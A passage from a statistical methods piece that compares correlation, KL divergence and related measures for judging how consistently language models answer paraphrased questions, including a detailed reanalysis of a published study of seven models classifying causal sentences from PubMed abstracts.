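On a five-point scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and moving from "agree" to "strongly disagree" gives 3. Comparing the average answers would also distinguish these cases, but it would miss a model that goes from always choosing the middle option to choosing each extreme half the time. The average stays the same, while the Wasserstein distance is 2. The measure assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, which is debatable for attitudes. It is meaningless for options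 without an order, because renumbering them would change the result.

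## Why the measures contradict each other

A different one of the four pairs looks most consistent under each measure. Pearson correlation is highest for pair 3, Spearman correlation is highest for pair 2, and KL divergence is lowest for pair 1, even though pair 1 has the worst possible score on both correlations.

| Pair | Situation | r | ρ | D(p‖q) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undecided model, order reversed | −1 | −1 | 0.016 |
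| 2 | same preference, changed confidence | 0.78 | 1 | 1.48 |
| 3 | same answer, reshuffled tail | 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| 4 | confident flip | −0.30 | 0.8 | 3.13 |

The two correlations differ because ρ doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between options. In pair 1 the gaps are all equal, so r and ρ are equal. KL divergence and r differ for a separate, geometric reason.

### The triangle formed by two answer distributions

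Let a and b be the distances of p and q from the uniform distribution, and let d be the distance between p and q. These are the sides of a triangle with the uniform distribution at one corner, and r is the cosine of the angle at that corner. By the law of cosines,

$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i - q_i)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\,r$$

In pair 1, p and q lie in opposite directions from the uniform distribution, but each is only 0.045 away from it, so the distance between them is 0.09. In pair 4, the angle between the two directions is smaller, about 108°, but each distribution is 0.80 from uniform and the distance between them is 1.29.

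Climate scientists use the same triangle to compare simulations with observations. *Summarizing Multiple Aspects of Model Performance in a Single Diagram* (Taylor, 2000) plots how well 28 atmospheric models reproduced the yearly cycle of rainfall over India. Three models had similarly high correlations with the observed cycle, but one made the seasonal swing much too small and another made it far too large. A fourth got the size of the swing about right but started the monsoon too early, which lowered its correlation. For answer distributions, an error in the size of the swing corresponds to a change in confidence, and an error in its timing corresponds to a change in preference.

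Taylor also describes a revision to one climate model that made its simulated air pressure at sea level correlate slightly less well with observations. The average error still fell, because the simulated variations were closer in size to the real ones.

### From distance to KL divergence

KL divergence is related to the distance d when p and q are close. Write qᵢ = pᵢ + δᵢ, where the changes δᵢ sum to zero, and use the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2:

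$$D(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta_i}{p_i}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}$$

*Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2012) derives this formula and points out that D(q‖p) is the same at this level of accuracy. If all the probabilities are also near 1/K, dividing by pᵢ is about the same as multiplying by K, so KL divergence is about K/2 times d².

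The entropy gap g, which is ln K minus the entropy, is exactly the KL divergence from a distribution to the uniform one. The gaps of p and q are therefore about K/2 times a² and b². Substituting all this into the law of cosines gives

$$D(p\,\|\,q) \approx g_p + g_q - 2r\sqrt{g_p\,g_q}$$

and if the two distributions are equally spread out, so that both gaps equal g,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) \approx 2g(1 - r)$$

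In pair 1, g is 0.0040 and r is −1, so the rule gives 0.016, which matches the exact value.

Since r can't be less than −1, the rule limits KL divergence to 4g. An undecided model therefore always has a low KL divergence, even if every paraphrase completely reverses its preferences. If r is 0, the rule gives 0.008 nats for a model as undecided as the one in pair 1 and 0.21 nats for one whose probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The second value is 27 times the first, although the preferences are equally unrelated in both cases. In the same models, Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found low divergences, which they took as a sign of relative stability, and correlations near zero, which they took as a sign of weak consistency.

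When r is 1 and only the confidence changes, the formula reduces to (√g_p − √g_q)². For example, halving the spread of (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) gives a KL divergence of 0.028 by this formula, while the exact value is 0.030. KL divergence therefore combines changes in confidence and changes in preference in one number.

### Where the approximation fails

The 2g(1 − r) rule treats changes in all options alike, but the exact KL divergence depends on how probable the changing options are. For (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), swapping either the top two options or the bottom two gives r = ρ = 0.8, so the rule gives 0.043 nats in both cases. The exact values are 0.029 nats for the top two and 0.069 for the bottom two. These errors partly cancel in an average. Over all 24 orders of the second distribution, the mean KL divergence is 0.228 nats, and the rule gives 0.213.

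The error is much larger when a model is confident. For pair 3, the rule gives 0.0014, about one-sixteenth of the true 0.022. Dividing each squared change by pᵢ, as in the first approximation above, gives 0.027, which is much closer.

That sum is half of the chi-square divergence, with p in the denominator. *Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) notes that half the chi-square divergence approximates KL divergence but can be smaller than it, whereas the full chi-square divergence is an upper bound. For D(q‖p) in pair 2, half the chi-square is 0.68, the KL divergence is 0.77 and the full chi-square is 1.35.

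For pair 4, the rule gives 2.87, close to the true value of 3.13, but this is partly luck. With four options, the rule can never exceed 3.70, while KL divergence has no upper limit. For example, if a model switches answers with a confidence of 0.999 each time and spreads the remaining probability evenly, KL divergence is 8.0 and the rule gives 3.7. The link between distance and entropy gap also weakens as the number of options grows. For a completely certain answer, K/2 times a² is 1.5 with four options, near the true gap of 1.39, but 4.5 with ten options, where the true gap is 2.30.

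The approximation also gives the same value in both directions, although the exact KL divergence depends on direction when changes are large. In pair 2, K/2 times d² is 0.90, while the exact values are 1.48 starting from the undecided distribution and 0.77 in the other direction. *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust* (2023) describes the same effect in a comparison of human labels with model predictions, where KL divergence is high mainly on items that divide the annotators but not the model.

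Divergences that are nearly proportional for small changes can have quite different effects for large ones. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, trained Qwen3-8B to match the predictions it makes when it can see a worked solution. These often overlapped little with its unaided predictions. Average accuracy on other mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.9% to 43.8% after training with KL divergence, and to 44.4% with KL divergence in the opposite direction. With Jensen-Shannon divergence and the same training data, accuracy was 51.8%.

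### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lin's concordance coefficient, the modified correlation mentioned in connection with the calipers, multiplies r by a penalty for differences in mean and spread. In terms of the means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σ_pq, it is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\sigma_{pq}}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + (\mu_p - \mu_q)^2}$$

Both answer distributions have a mean of 1/K, so the last term in the denominator disappears. The variances are a²/K and b²/K and the covariance is abr/K, which leaves

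$$\rho_c = \frac{2ab\,r}{a^2 + b^2} = 1 - \frac{d^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

For pair 2, the penalty is 0.50 and the coefficient falls to 0.39. In the other three pairs the spread doesn't change, so the coefficient equals r.

The second form of the equation shows why pair 1 still gets −1. The coefficient compares the squared distance between p and q with their squared distances from uniform. In pair 1, the squared distance between p and q is only 0.008, but the squared distances from uniform add up to 0.004, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.008/0.004 = −1. Near uniform, Lin's coefficient is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence to the sum of the two entropy gaps. Dividing by that sum removes the information about size that made KL divergence useful.

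*The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient, and the Mean Square* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) proves that a smaller squared error doesn't guarantee a higher value of Lin's concordance coefficient. For example, d² is 56 times larger in pair 2 than in pair 1, yet pair 2 has the higher coefficient. The paper also derives the highest and lowest coefficients possible for a given error. The coefficient is highest when every value moves away from the mean in proportion to its deviation from it, and lowest when every value moves towards the mean in the same proportion. If (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.475, 0.325, 0.175, 0.025), the coefficient is 0.92. If it becomes (0.325, 0.275, 0.225, 0.175), the coefficient is 0.80, although the same amount of probability has moved. A study that reports Lin's coefficient therefore also needs a distance such as TVD.

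### Working back from the readings

Disagreements between the measures are useful for diagnosis because each combination of readings on a question can occur only in certain situations. The table below covers all eight combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to the same-wording baseline, since no fixed threshold works for every number of answer options.

| r | ρ | KL | What could have happened | What to check |
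|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | Little changed, or two nearly tied top options swapped | Answer flip |
| high | high | high | Confidence changed, or an unlikely option almost vanished | Entropy, which changes a lot only in the first case |
| high | low | low | Unlikely options changed places, perhaps along with two nearly tied top options | Answer flip |
| high | low | high | Very unlikely options changed places, or confidence changed as well | TVD, which is small in the first case |
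| low | high | low | An undecided model changed its order slightly | Entropy, then answer flip |
| low | high | high | A confident answer moved to the runner-up, or the model settled on one of several near-equal favourites | Answer flip |
| low | low | low | An undecided model reordered its options, or sampling noise did | Entropy and the same-wording baseline |
| low | low | high | The model changed its answer, or kept it but changed its confidence and the order of the rest | Answer flip |

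KL divergence can be high even when the model's top answer is stable, as in the fourth row. If (0.90, 0.099, 0.0009, 0.0001) becomes (0.90, 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.099), KL divergence is 0.68 nats and ρ is 0.2, but r is 0.98 and TVD is only 0.10.

When r and KL divergence are both low, the model must be undecided under both wordings. This can be proved without the near-uniform approximation. The options that gain probability gain a total equal to TVD, and the others lose the same total, so d² is at most 2 × TVD². By Pinsker's inequality, that is at most the KL divergence. If r is zero or negative, the law of cosines also makes a² + b² at most d², and therefore

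$$a^2 + b^2 \;\leq\; D(p\,\|\,q)$$

When r is negative and the KL divergence between two distributions over four options is 0.016, neither distribution can be more than 0.126 from uniform in Euclidean distance, so no option can have a probability above 0.36. These two values are therefore enough to show that the model had no strong preference among the options under either wording.

Sampling noise can produce the same readings. Suppose a model gives all four options a probability of 0.25 under both wordings, and a researcher samples 200 replies to each. By the near-uniform approximation, the two estimates will have an average KL divergence of about (K − 1)/200 = 0.015, and r will average 0. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (Canonne, Sun and Suresh, 2023) cites a similar limit for a single estimate. If the researcher adds 1 to every count, the average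 divergence from the true distribution to an estimate from n samples is at most (K − 1)/n.

Entropy distinguishes a change in confidence from most other changes, so a study should report it for each wording. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) supplements KL divergence with a correlation of entropies across items. With paraphrases, this correlation would show whether a model is unsure about the same questions in both wordings. But it would miss an equal rise in entropy on every question, so the average entropy for each wording is still necessary.

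For questions with a right answer, it also helps to know how often paraphrasing turns a correct answer into an incorrect one and how often it does the reverse. Faghih and colleagues report the two rates separately.

This kind of diagnosis only works if all the measures are computed from the same answer distributions. Yang and colleagues calculated KL divergence from token probabilities in a single run but took flip rates from a majority vote over three runs. In a further check on ten sampled answers per prompt, they found 14 cases in which the edited prompts gave detectably different answers from the originals. Twelve of these weren't significant in the main test, which compared the edits with paraphrases. They don't try to separate the effect of the paraphrase baseline from that of the different statistics and test designs.

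## A published case: seven models classifying causal sentences

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues published r, ρ and KL divergence for the same answers from seven models, and which models appear consistent depends on the measure. KL divergence is lowest for four models that were close to guessing. Both correlations are highest for Qwen-7B and close to zero for most of the others.

### The experiment

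The researchers tested whether models classify sentences about causes better if the sentences were in their training data. They used conclusions from abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Each sentence belonged to one of four classes. "The drug lowers blood pressure" would be direct causal, "the drug may lower blood pressure" conditional causal, and "the drug is associated with lower blood pressure" correlational. The fourth class is for sentences that state no relationship. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence, making six wordings with the original. The researchers also randomised the order of the answer options.

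About half the sentences came from The Pile, a public training dataset, and half from abstracts published too recently to be in the models' training data. The three Pythia models and GPT-J were trained on The Pile. The two Dolly models are Pythia models further trained to follow instructions. Qwen-7B, which wasn't trained on The Pile, served as a control. All seven models date from 2021 to 2023 and are much weaker than today's leading models.

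The ranges below cover four averages for each model, one each for original and paraphrased sentences in the older and newer sets. Entropy and KL divergence are in nats.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean entropy | r | ρ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 24.8% | 1.34 | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 1.32 | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.00 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
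| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.02 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| GPT-J | 17.5% | 1.35 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.91 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 1.05 to 1.19 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.53 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 2.24 to 2.48 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.8% | 0.29 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.49 to 0.60 |

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues interpreted low KL divergences as stability under paraphrasing, and the higher divergences of Dolly and Qwen as greater sensitivity to it. They interpreted low correlations as weak consistency. They concluded that models treat sentences with the same meaning "as unrelated inputs". They didn't try to reconcile these interpretations, although Pythia can hardly be stable under paraphrasing if it treats paraphrases as unrelated inputs.

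The problem is especially clear with Pythia 7B and Dolly 7B, because Dolly started from Pythia's weights. Instruction training raised the KL divergence about eightfold and cut the entropy from 1.32 to 0.91, but left r close to zero. The extra divergence may therefore mean only that Dolly gives more confident answers, which are as unrelated to each other as Pythia's were.

### Flat answers: Pythia and GPT-J

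We can test this explanation with the published entropies. Pythia 1.4B has an entropy gap g of 1.386 − 1.34 = 0.046. If its answers to two wordings were unrelated, r would be 0, and the approximation 2g(1 − r) from the previous section would give a KL divergence of 0.09. The published values are 0.06 to 0.11. For the two larger Pythia models, g is 0.066 and the same calculation gives 0.13, while the published values are 0.11 to 0.15.

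Unrelated, nearly flat answers would thus produce divergences as low as Pythia's. Even if every paraphrase had completely reversed the larger models' preferences, the approximation would give only 0.27, about a quarter of Dolly 7B's value.

Flatness also explains why Pythia 1.4B's KL divergence is lower for original sentences (about 0.06) than for paraphrases (about 0.10). Since r is zero for both, the lower value does not show that the model handles the originals more consistently. By the same rule, entropy gaps of 0.03 and 0.05 would account for the difference. The paper reports that this model's entropy differs between originals and paraphrases, with an effect size of 0.88. If the test subtracts paraphrases from originals, the positive effect size means that the answers to originals were flatter, as the rule requires. However, the paper's text describes the Pythia models as less certain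 on paraphrases, so the direction needs checking.

GPT-J's correlations of 0.11 to 0.18 are small, but they aren't chance, because the standard error with more than a thousand sentences would be about 0.015. Its accuracy of 17.5% is also too far below the 25% expected from random guessing. The older set contained 234 direct causal sentences, 113 conditional causal, 489 correlational and 598 with no relationship. Always answering "direct causal" would score 16%, and always answering "conditional causal" would score 8%. A weak preference for these two rarer classes would explain both the low accuracy and the slightly positive correlation.

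### Occasional confident flips: Qwen

By the conversion for confident answers, Qwen's correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 correspond to the same top answer in about 78 to 83% of pairs. The other 17 to 22% could account for all of its KL divergence. Suppose Qwen always gives its top answer a probability of 0.94 and each other option 0.02, which matches its mean entropy of 0.29. The KL divergence is then 0 for two wordings with the same top answer and about 3.6 for two with different top answers, which averages 0.60 to 0.77 over all pairs.

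The published values are somewhat lower, at 0.49 to 0.60, or 2.7 to 3.0 nats per flip. Flips at a confidence of about 0.90 would give this result, so Qwen probably changed its answer mostly on sentences where its confidence was lower.

Qwen's calibration error supports this. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, which is 0.328 + 0.493 = 0.82. According to the paper, most of Qwen's answers had a confidence above 0.95, so a large minority must have had much less. At a mean confidence of 0.82, the lowest possible mean entropy is 0.25, reached only when every answer is either certain or an exact tie between two options. Qwen's mean entropy is close to that, at 0.29. This comparison assumes that the confidence and entropy figures come from the same rescaled probabilities. Flips between nearly tied options barely lower r, so Qwen's real flip rate could be higher than 22%.

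If Qwen had ordered the three options below its top answer at random, its Spearman correlation (ρ) would have been between 0.43 and 0.47. The published values are 0.73 to 0.78, almost the same as the Pearson values (r). Either Qwen kept those three options in a fairly stable order, or their probabilities were recorded as zero, which makes ρ equal to r.

High consistency doesn't show that Qwen was responding to the content of the sentences. A model that always answered "correlational" would have an r of 1 and would be right on 34% of the older sentences, close to Qwen's 32.8%. Qwen probably didn't do this, because average accuracy on correlational sentences was 26% across the seven models, and if Qwen had got all of them right, the other six would have averaged only 14%. It could still have had a milder preference for one class. Comparing its answers across pairs of unrelated sentences would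 test for this, because a fixed preference would make those answers correlate too.

### Wording or option order: Dolly

The Dolly models were much more confident than Pythia but no more accurate. One possible explanation is that they favoured a particular letter. Suppose Dolly 7B always gives one letter a probability of 0.715 and each of the other three 0.095, which matches its entropy of 0.91. If the options are shuffled separately for each wording, the mean r by content is 0, as in the earlier example of a model that favours the letter A. The KL divergence is 0 in the quarter of cases where the favoured letter falls on the same class both times and 1.25 in the rest, for an average of 0.94. For Dolly 12B, the probabilities that match its entropy are 0.87 and 0.043, and the average KL divergence is 1.86.

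The published values are higher, at 1.05 to 1.19 and 2.24 to 2.48, probably because the remaining probability wasn't evenly spread. For any distribution p whose entries land on the classes in random order, the average KL divergence is

$$\overline{D} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i - H(p)$$

This follows from averaging ln qᵢ over all orders, which gives the same value for every option. The first term grows quickly when some options are very unlikely. For example, (0.60, 0.32, 0.05, 0.03) has an entropy of 0.93, close to Dolly 7B's, but gives an average divergence of 1.11. Dolly 7B's accuracy and calibration error limit its mean confidence to 0.60, so this distribution is more realistic than one with 0.715 on the top letter.

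A model that responded erratically to the wording would produce the same numbers. If each paraphrase led Dolly to a random class with the same confidence, the top answers would still agree a quarter of the time, and both r and KL divergence would be unchanged. The published measures therefore can't distinguish sensitivity to paraphrasing from a preference for a letter.

Another result in the paper fits better with a preference for letters. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found a consistency above 0.7 and an accuracy below 0.3 across the wordings on 60 to 75% of sentences, depending on the model. They suggest that these sentences are inherently ambiguous. They give no formula for the consistency score. If it is the share of the six wordings that get the most common answer, a score above 0.7 means at least five matching answers. If that happened on 60% of sentences, at least 45% of all pairs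 of wordings would agree, but Dolly's correlations correspond to only 26 to 29%.

The two results are compatible if the consistency score compared answer letters while the correlations compared classes. A model that always picked A would be perfectly consistent by letter, but with the options shuffled each time, it would be right on at most one of the six wordings for 53% of sentences. That is a little below the reported range, though GPT-J's lower accuracy would raise it to 72%. This evidence is indirect, since the score may have measured something else.

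### What the paper leaves unclear

The newest version of the paper, published in November 2025, has the same consistency table as the preprint and no link to code. It also omits several details that affect how to interpret the results.

The most important uncertainty is how the researchers matched the options. They randomised the order "for each question", which could mean once per sentence or separately for every wording. If all six wordings of a sentence shared one order, a preference for a letter would always favour the same class and produce high correlations. Dolly's correlations near zero would then show real sensitivity to wording. If the order changed between wordings and the vectors were compared by letter, Dolly could have chosen the same class every time, and Qwen's high r could come from repeatedly choosing the same letter. Qwen's accuracy is some evidence against that explanation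 of its high r, because a fixed letter would be right only 25% of the time.

It is also unclear which pairs the "Original" and "Paraphrase" rows compare. An original sentence has only one wording, so there is no obvious second distribution for the comparison. The two rows differ by at most 0.06 in r for each model and dataset, but how to interpret this small difference depends on what was compared.

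The "Original" rows may compare repeated runs of the same sentence with the options in different orders. If so, they would be a same-wording baseline, and their similarity to the "Paraphrase" rows would mean that rewording itself had almost no effect. For Qwen in the older set, converting r to agreement gives 83.3% for originals and 82.2% for paraphrases. Dolly's large KL divergences would then come almost entirely from something other than paraphrasing, which would contradict the claim that instruction-tuned models are more sensitive to paraphrasing.

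Alternatively, the "Original" rows may compare each original with its five paraphrases, while the "Paraphrase" rows compare the paraphrases with each other. Similar values would then mean only that the original wording wasn't unusual. That would fit the authors' view that the models hadn't memorised the originals, but the comparison would have no baseline for separating the effect of wording from that of option order.

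The number of options is uncertain too. The paper defines four classes, but its sample question lists a fifth option, "Other". The results suggest the calculations used four. With five options, the maximum entropy is 1.61, so Pythia's entropy gap would be about 0.27 and unrelated answers would have a KL divergence of roughly 0.5, far above the published values. If the calculations had included "Other" but it had always received almost no probability, Pythia's correlations would have been high.

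The paper doesn't give the direction of the KL divergence or explain how it handled zeros. The direction matters little for Pythia, whose answers were nearly flat, but the handling of zeros could matter a great deal for Qwen and Dolly. If the software replaced missing probabilities with 10⁻¹⁰, a single flip could add more than 20 nats. Such flips were probably rare for Qwen, which averaged about 3 nats per flip, but a larger constant could have lowered the results in a way readers couldn't detect.

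### The conclusion about causal understanding

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that models fail at this task because they lack a structured representation of causes, and that more exposure to causal sentences wouldn't help. The consistency figures only weakly support this, because they are equally compatible with a model that can't answer multiple-choice questions reliably. This is a particular concern because Pythia and GPT-J had no instruction training. The paper doesn't report coverage, so readers can't tell how often these models would have answered with a letter.

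The comparison of older and newer sentences is more robust, because any bias toward a letter would affect both sets equally. In the models trained on The Pile, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two sets. But a model that chooses by letter would be no more accurate on sentences it had memorised. The same problem affects a second task, in which the models chose between an original sentence and alternatives such as paraphrases. They picked the original 24.8% of the time, about the 25% expected from always choosing the same letter among four shuffled options.

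The task may not require much causal understanding either. Kanjirangat, Antonucci and Zaffalon had earlier tested models on the same source dataset in *On the Limitations of Zero-Shot Classification of Causal Relations by LLMs*. They pointed out that identifying the classes depends on particular language patterns. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.37 without help and 0.51 when the prompt listed cues such as "associated with" and "may". BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached 0.87 after training on labelled sentences from the dataset, and 0.81 with only 500 of them. BERT seems more likely to have learned to recognise these cues than to have understood causes better than GPT-3.5.

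The names of the classes also affect the results. Kim, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Understand Causal Language in Science Claims?*, found that ChatGPT interpreted "conditional causal" as "causal under certain conditions", whereas the dataset uses it for claims expressed with uncertainty. When they replaced "conditional causal" with "possible direct causal" in the prompt, ChatGPT's average F1 score on 200 sentences rose from 0.486 to 0.631, and its score for that class rose from 0.164 to 0.578. The sample question in the study of seven models describes each class, which may have reduced this confusion, but conditional sentences still had the lowest accuracy, at 19%.

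Newer models do much better on a related task. *Automated classification of causal relations* (Magnifico, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish types of causal relation in a different dataset. The best F1 scores were 0.842 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.846 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but these scores make it hard to generalize from seven small, older models to language models as a whole.

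## From single questions to a score for a model

The consistency figures for Qwen-7B and the other six models were averages over more than a thousand sentences. Averaging removes much of the noise in single questions, but two models with the same average can behave very differently.

### Averages over questions

Suppose a model keeps its answer on 95 of 100 questions, with a KL divergence of 0.022 nats on each, as in pair 3. On the other five it confidently switches answers, with a divergence of 3.13 nats on each, as in pair 4. The mean is 0.18 nats, and the five flips account for 88% of it. A second model could have a divergence of 0.18 nats on every question, and so the same mean, without ever changing an answer. This is guaranteed if its top answer always leads by more than 0.6 in probability, because a flip would then require a divergence above 0.18 nats.

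The median separates the two models, at 0.022 nats for the first and 0.18 for the second. But the first model's median would still be 0.022 if it flipped on 40 questions instead of five, so a study should report the mean, the median and the flip rate together. Smoothing can distort the mean further, because a very small smoothing constant can produce a flip of 20 nats, which alone adds 0.2 nats to the mean over 100 questions.

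Mean r has a different weakness, which is that r varies widely from question to question. With four options, its standard deviation is 0.58 when the answers are unrelated, so the mean needs a confidence interval. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one option and keeps its answer on 160 of 200 questions. Its r is about 1 on those and about −1/3 on the other 40, which gives a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.53. The standard error is 0.53/√200 = 0.038, and the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.81. This corresponds to the model keeping its top answer on 74 to 86% of questions.

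This calculation assumes that the values of r are independent, which is false when each question has several paraphrases. Six wordings of 200 questions make 3,000 pairs, but the 15 pairs from one question share wordings and a topic. Treating all 3,000 as independent would make the interval about a quarter as wide. It is safer to average the pairs within each question first. One can then draw 200 questions at random with replacement, recompute the mean, repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method is called the *bootstrap*. It also works for KL divergence, whose values are too skewed for the usual formula in small samples.

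A researcher can use a *permutation test* to check whether the mean r could have arisen if the two wordings of a question had nothing in common. The researcher pairs the first wording of each question with the second wording of a different question, chosen at random, and recomputes the mean r. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a mean r at least as high as the observed one.

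The result depends on whether one shuffles the questions or the options. A model that always puts 0.85 on the letter A has a mean r of 1 if the options keep their order. Shuffling the questions also gives 1 every time, which correctly indicates that the answers don't depend on the question. Shuffling the options within each question would give a mean near 0, so the model would look significantly consistent.

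A model can pass the test even if its answers are only slightly more consistent than chance. With 200 four-option questions and a model that doesn't prefer any letter, a mean r above about 0.08 is significant at the 5% level. For a confident model, a mean r of 0.08 means giving the same top answer to both wordings on about 31% of questions, compared with 25% by chance.

### Correlation across questions

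With two options, r within a question can only be 1 or −1. Many studies of yes-or-no questions therefore list the probability of "yes" on every question under wording A, list it again under wording B, and correlate the two lists. Each pair of numbers now comes from a question instead of an option, so a study with 200 questions has 200 pairs.

This correlation depends on how much the questions differ from each other. Let V be the variance of the underlying probabilities across questions, and suppose that each wording adds independent noise with variance σ². Both lists share the variance V, and each has a total variance of V + σ², so

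$$r = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose that each wording moves the probability of "yes" up or down by 0.04 at random, so σ is 0.04. Half the questions then have the same probability under both wordings, and the other half differ by 0.08. The table applies this noise to different sets of questions:

| Underlying probability of "yes" | r across questions | Answer flips | Mean KL divergence (nats) |
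|---|---|---|---|
| half at 0.05, half at 0.95 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.046 |
| spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.68 | 20% | 0.0065 |
| all at 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.0064 |

The wording has the same effect on the probabilities in every row, but r ranges from 0 to 0.99. KL divergence is highest where r is highest, because a change from 0.01 to 0.09 is a ninefold increase. A researcher could raise r across questions by adding questions with obvious answers.

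A correlation across questions also does not detect a shift that affects all questions equally. If wording B adds 0.2 to every probability of "yes", r is still 1. Bland and Altman's objection therefore applies fully here, whereas it applied only partly within a question, and their remedy of looking at the differences works as intended.

The method also requires an option that means the same thing in every question. "Yes" and "agree" qualify, but the second option in a list of gases is unrelated to the second option in a list of capital cities. For such questions, one can correlate the probabilities of the right answer instead.

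Kumar and colleagues combined a measure within items with a correlation across items. Their pronoun study varied the context of a sentence, not its wording, but the statistics work the same way. For each of 360 test sentences, they measured the KL divergence caused by an extra sentence. For 279 of these test sentences, there were published ratings of how feminine people consider roles such as mechanic. They used Spearman correlation to compare these ratings with how often the model chose the feminine pronoun.

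Without the extra sentence, this correlation was significant in four of the five models. It mostly weakened or disappeared when the extra sentence contained a pronoun for someone else. KL divergence alone couldn't have shown this, because it would also have increased if the extra pronoun had raised the probability of "she" by the same amount in every sentence. That change would have left the order of the sentences, and so the Spearman correlation, the same.

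A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that stereotypes stopped influencing the model. If the extra pronoun pushes most sentences close to the same probability, V shrinks and noise hides whatever order remains. The same may have happened when Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B at other temperatures and found that, without the extra sentence, the correlation with stereotypes was lower at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature moves every probability toward 0.5 without changing the order, which probably lowered the correlation by making the sampled frequencies harder to tell apart.

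Averaging over sentences also makes the problem of zeros more serious, because one infinite divergence makes the whole average infinite. The paper plots finite averages, so either no sentence produced an infinite value or the software handled infinite values in a way the paper doesn't describe.

### Sampling error and the same-wording baseline

Estimating answer distributions from sampled replies inflates KL divergence even when the wording has no effect. Suppose that a researcher takes two samples of n replies from the same distribution p. The difference δᵢ between the two estimates for option i has a variance of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Putting this into the approximation ½Σδᵢ²/pᵢ gives

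$$\overline{D} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2p_i(1-p_i)}{n\,p_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i) = \frac{K-1}{n}$$

The probabilities cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on how confident the model is. With four options and 20 replies per wording, the result is 0.15 nats, more than nine times the divergence of pair 1. Reducing it to 0.01 nats would take 300 replies per wording.

The formula assumes that every option appears reasonably often. An option with a probability of 0.03 has a 54% chance of not appearing in 20 replies, and the KL divergence then depends on the smoothing. Jensen-Shannon divergence is never infinite, but it is still inflated by about 0.04 nats, roughly a quarter as much as KL divergence. Total variation distance (TVD) is inflated too. If a model always answers the atmosphere question with probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04), two samples of 20 replies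 have an average TVD of about 0.16. Quadrupling the number of replies halves the average TVD but cuts the average KL divergence to a quarter.

A same-wording baseline measures this inflation directly if each repeat has as many replies as the paraphrase. If the mean KL divergence is 0.19 nats between paraphrases and 0.15 between repeats, wording accounts for roughly 0.04. Subtraction works for KL divergence because, for small changes, the noise and the real change contribute separately to the sum of squares. It doesn't work for TVD, where the two partly overlap, so it is better to show the TVD baseline next to the result.

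A permutation test can also check a single question. The researcher pools the replies to both wordings, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and recomputes the divergence, repeating this many times. Suppose nitrogen gets 14 of 20 replies under one wording and 9 of 20 under the other, with the remaining gases counted as one option. A gap at least that large appears in 20% of random splits. A fall from 70% to 45% therefore isn't good evidence that the wording affected replies to that question, although the same fall on many questions would be good evidence of an effect.

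Baselines matter even more when the answers are free text. Researchers then often convert each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the embeddings are. It isn't obvious what score unrelated replies would get on this scale. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between replies was above 0.8. Replies paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

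If replies to an identical request have a similarity of 0.80 and unrelated replies have a similarity of 0.15, then a similarity of 0.75 between replies to paraphrases is 92% of the way from the unrelated score to the identical-request score, which could be close to the most one could expect. But a high value needn't reflect anything particular to the model. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between replies from *different* models to the same request. Embeddings can also place opposite statements close together, such as "the patient has chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain", so they are a poor way to detect changed answers to factual questions.

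### Scores and rankings of several models

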